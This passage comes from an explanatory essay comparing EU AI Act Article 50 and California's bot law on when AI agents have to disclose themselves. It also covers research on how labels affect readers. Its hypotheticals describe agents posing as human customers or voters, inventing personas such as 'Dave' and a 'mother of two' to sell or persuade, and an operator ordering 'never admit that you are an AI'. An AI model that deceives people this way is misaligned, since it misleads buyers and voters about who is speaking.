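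No label is needed if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts. Correcting spelling doesn't count, and neither does quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. The director therefore couldn't rely on the exemption if she only skimmed her forty-first draft. The exemption also no longer applies if the agent makes a substantive change after she has approved the text.

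The person or organisation with editorial responsibility should also publish its identity and contact details somewhere easy to find. An operator who wants to leave off the AI label therefore has to give readers someone to complain to, which may help someone like the baker more than the label would.

Like California, the EU doesn't make platforms responsible for these disclosures when they only pass on other people's posts, but the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks.

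### What applies in December 2026

All of these Article 50 duties now apply, and most took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave developers until 2 December to meet the machine-readable marking duty for systems already on the market before 2 August (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The same amendment postponed many of the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit decisions, to December 2027 or later, but those rules have little to do with an agent that answers posts.

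The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €400,000 could pay at most €12,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. According to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Poland's AI office began work on 28 October as the first complete national enforcement body in the EU, and common technical standards for marking were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

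Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules on marking and labelling. According to the European Commission, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part for developers, and companies such as Lufthansa and Getty Images have signed the part for operators. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The code doesn't cover the duty to reveal an agent in conversation, so developers have to decide how an agent should introduce itself in a thread with many participants.

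Article 50 also doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A team that repeated the Zurich experiment inside the EU with a purpose-built system might therefore owe its subjects no notice under the Act, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. California's law wouldn't require notice either, unless the accounts were trying to sell something or win votes.

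### Three posts under both laws

Suppose a shoe shop's agent runs an account as Dave, a marathon runner, and tells someone who asks for advice, "I've run 500 miles in these and they still look new." In California, this breaks the bot law if the shop set up Dave to fool customers, because the shop is hiding the machine and lying about the shoes to make a sale. If the agent instead writes truthfully from the shop's own account that the blue pair costs $80, the bot law requires no disclosure, even if every customer thinks a person is typing. Under the new law, a very large retailer would have to tell customers that a machine was answering them if they were likely to be misled.

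In the EU, the developer must make the agent disclose that it is an AI in both versions and mark its output as AI-generated. The shop doesn't have to label an ordinary advertisement, but it might have to if the agent claimed that the shoes prevent knee injuries, because health claims can be matters of public interest. EU consumer law would prohibit the agent from posing as Dave regardless, since a trader may not pose as a consumer.

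The second agent writes about a local election: "Councillor Reed voted to close the library. Vote for Patel on Thursday." In California, if Reed did vote that way, the operator isn't deceiving anyone about the content and can leave the account unlabelled. The outcome is less clear if the agent adds that it is a mother of two who uses the library every week. This invented mother's support for Patel would be part of the argument, so a prosecutor could reasonably call it a deception about content.

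In the European Union, the duty to label a post as AI-generated depends on who runs the agent. If Patel's party runs it, the party must label the post unless someone has checked the facts and the party takes editorial responsibility. A retired resident who runs it for his own satisfaction need not label anything, because the AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use from operators' duties. The Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes that individuals post on social media. The agent's developer must still make it disclose that it is an AI when it replies to someone. If somebody pays to place the post as an advertisement, a separate EU regulation on political advertising requires a label that names the sponsor.

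The third agent answers a friend who has asked its owner, "Are you still coming on Saturday?" It replies as the owner, "Can't wait!" California law doesn't require disclosure, because no sale or vote is involved. EU law doesn't require the owner to disclose anything, because his use is personal and the message isn't published. But the agent's developer must design it to tell the friend that it is an AI, because the guidelines mention agents that manage correspondence. If the owner reads the draft and sends it himself, nobody has to tell the friend that an AI wrote it.

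| Post | California | EU: developer | EU: operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling shoes | Disclose if the shop means to hide the bot and deceive buyers; very large businesses have a stricter duty from 2027 | Make the agent reveal itself in replies; mark the text | No label for an ordinary advertisement |
| Arguing about a local election | Disclose if the operator means to hide the bot and deceive voters | Make the agent reveal itself in replies; mark the text | A party or campaign labels unreviewed text; a private individual needn't |
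| Answering a friend as the owner | Nothing | Make the agent reveal itself, unless the owner reviews and sends the message; mark the text | Nothing |

California's bot law wouldn't have required Muse to disclose that it was an AI when it told the keyboard buyer that the seller was home, because the seller intended no deception. European Union law would have required Muse to disclose this.

### What labels do to buyers and readers

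These laws can protect people only if those people react to the disclosure, and experiments suggest that their reactions vary greatly with the machine's purpose.

Disclosure has its largest effect in sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient staff and about four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were more curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although the program was the same.

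The drop would probably be smaller today. The calls took place years before people became used to ChatGPT, and a shopper who has already asked about shoes may be more patient than someone who answers an unexpected call. Even so, the result explains why a company wouldn't volunteer this information, and it is a good argument for a legal duty to disclose it. But disclosure may also have led some customers to reject an offer that suited them because they disliked talking to a machine.

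Labels on news have a much smaller effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It also applied to true headlines and to ones a person had written, so the label didn't help people tell truth from falsehood.

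Labelling a political argument as AI-generated may have no measurable effect on how people respond to it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The messages moved people's support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

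The word "expert" may have made that AI sound more impressive than a plain "Automated" tag would, and the experiment couldn't rule out a small effect. But it is the most direct test of the election post, and it suggests that a voter who finds the argument about the library convincing will still find it convincing when the post is labeled. The voter isn't necessarily making a mistake, because whether a machine wrote the post doesn't change how Reed voted on closing the library or how good the argument is.

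The voter might want the label to help him judge how popular a candidate is. If fifty accounts support Patel, he may conclude that she is popular in his town, but one operator with fifty agents can easily create that impression. Labels on all fifty would warn him not to count the accounts as neighbours, but these experiments tested reactions to individual messages. A label that named the operator would also show him that all fifty belonged to the same person. Neither the headline experiment nor the policy experiment told participants whom the AI was speaking for, so they offer no evidence on how readers would use that information.

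Disclosure can also make people trust an honest operator less. Across thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI. This happened even when disclosure was compulsory, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. The food bank's director may lose a little goodwill by labelling her agent, but she would probably lose more if the baker revealed during a dispute that it was an AI.

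### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including labels, as well as to forbid it. Courts are most lenient about disclosure requirements in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer to include factual information about costs in his advertisements, because the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception. A requirement that a shoe seller's bot identify itself as a bot should pass that test easily.

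Political speech has much stronger protection. The Supreme Court protected unsigned leaflets in *McIntyre*, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) eight of the nine justices upheld a rule that certain election advertisements must identify who is responsible for them. An agent arguing about the library has something in common with both cases. Its operator may be a single resident with an opinion, as McIntyre was, but he can reach far more people than someone handing out leaflets.

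Enforcing a labeling rule could also threaten the anonymity of people who never used a bot. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, point out that an anonymous speaker accused of being a bot might have to reveal her identity to prove that she's human. Under California's narrow wording, a prosecutor needs evidence of deception and not just a suspicion that an account is automated. This avoids much of the danger, but it also means that the law hardly ever applies.

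Requiring only an "automated" label seems defensible even for political posts, because the label is factual, takes one word and leaves the speaker anonymous. But if an American state copied the European Commission's advice and required a resident's political agent to name its operator, it would be demanding the same disclosure that the Supreme Court did not let Ohio demand from McIntyre.

### Labels on everything, and operators who leave them off

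A lawful label can become useless if it appears everywhere. The Commission warns developers about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that people see constantly. Its own rules may encourage this habit, because the same notice goes on a reply about opening hours and on one that accuses a bakery of theft. A company worried about fines also has a reason to label anything doubtful, since adding a label is quicker than checking the facts.

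The exemption for reviewed text could prevent this, at least for news and politics. If operators labelled only what they had to, a label on such a post would mean that nobody had properly checked and taken responsibility for it. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted labelled headlines largely because they assumed AI had written them without human help. Under the European rule, that assumption would often be close to the truth. But the assumption stops being useful if careful publishers also label articles they have reviewed, which Article 50 allows.

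In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) accepts that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but argues that they can't by themselves deal with the wider threats to European democracies. The experiment on policy messages supports this argument. A government worried about persuasive agents would need other measures, such as limits on how many accounts one operator can run.

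The people most likely to deceive are also the least likely to label their bots, and other people's labels might even make their posts more convincing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 5,271 people in which putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Similarly, readers who are used to seeing AI labels on bots may take an unlabelled account for a person.

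Article 50 partly answers this by requiring developers to ensure that their agents are revealed as AI in conversation. A disclosure built into the software works for operators like the food bank's director, who never thought about the matter, and they may well outnumber the dishonest ones. It does little about an operator who writes "never admit that you are an AI" in the persona file, or who runs an open model that will follow such an instruction. Because the duty applies only to developers, an operator who switches off the notice may not breach it, unless he has changed the system so much that he counts as a developer himself. The EU could close that gap by forbidding operators to disable the notice, but an authority would still have to identify them.
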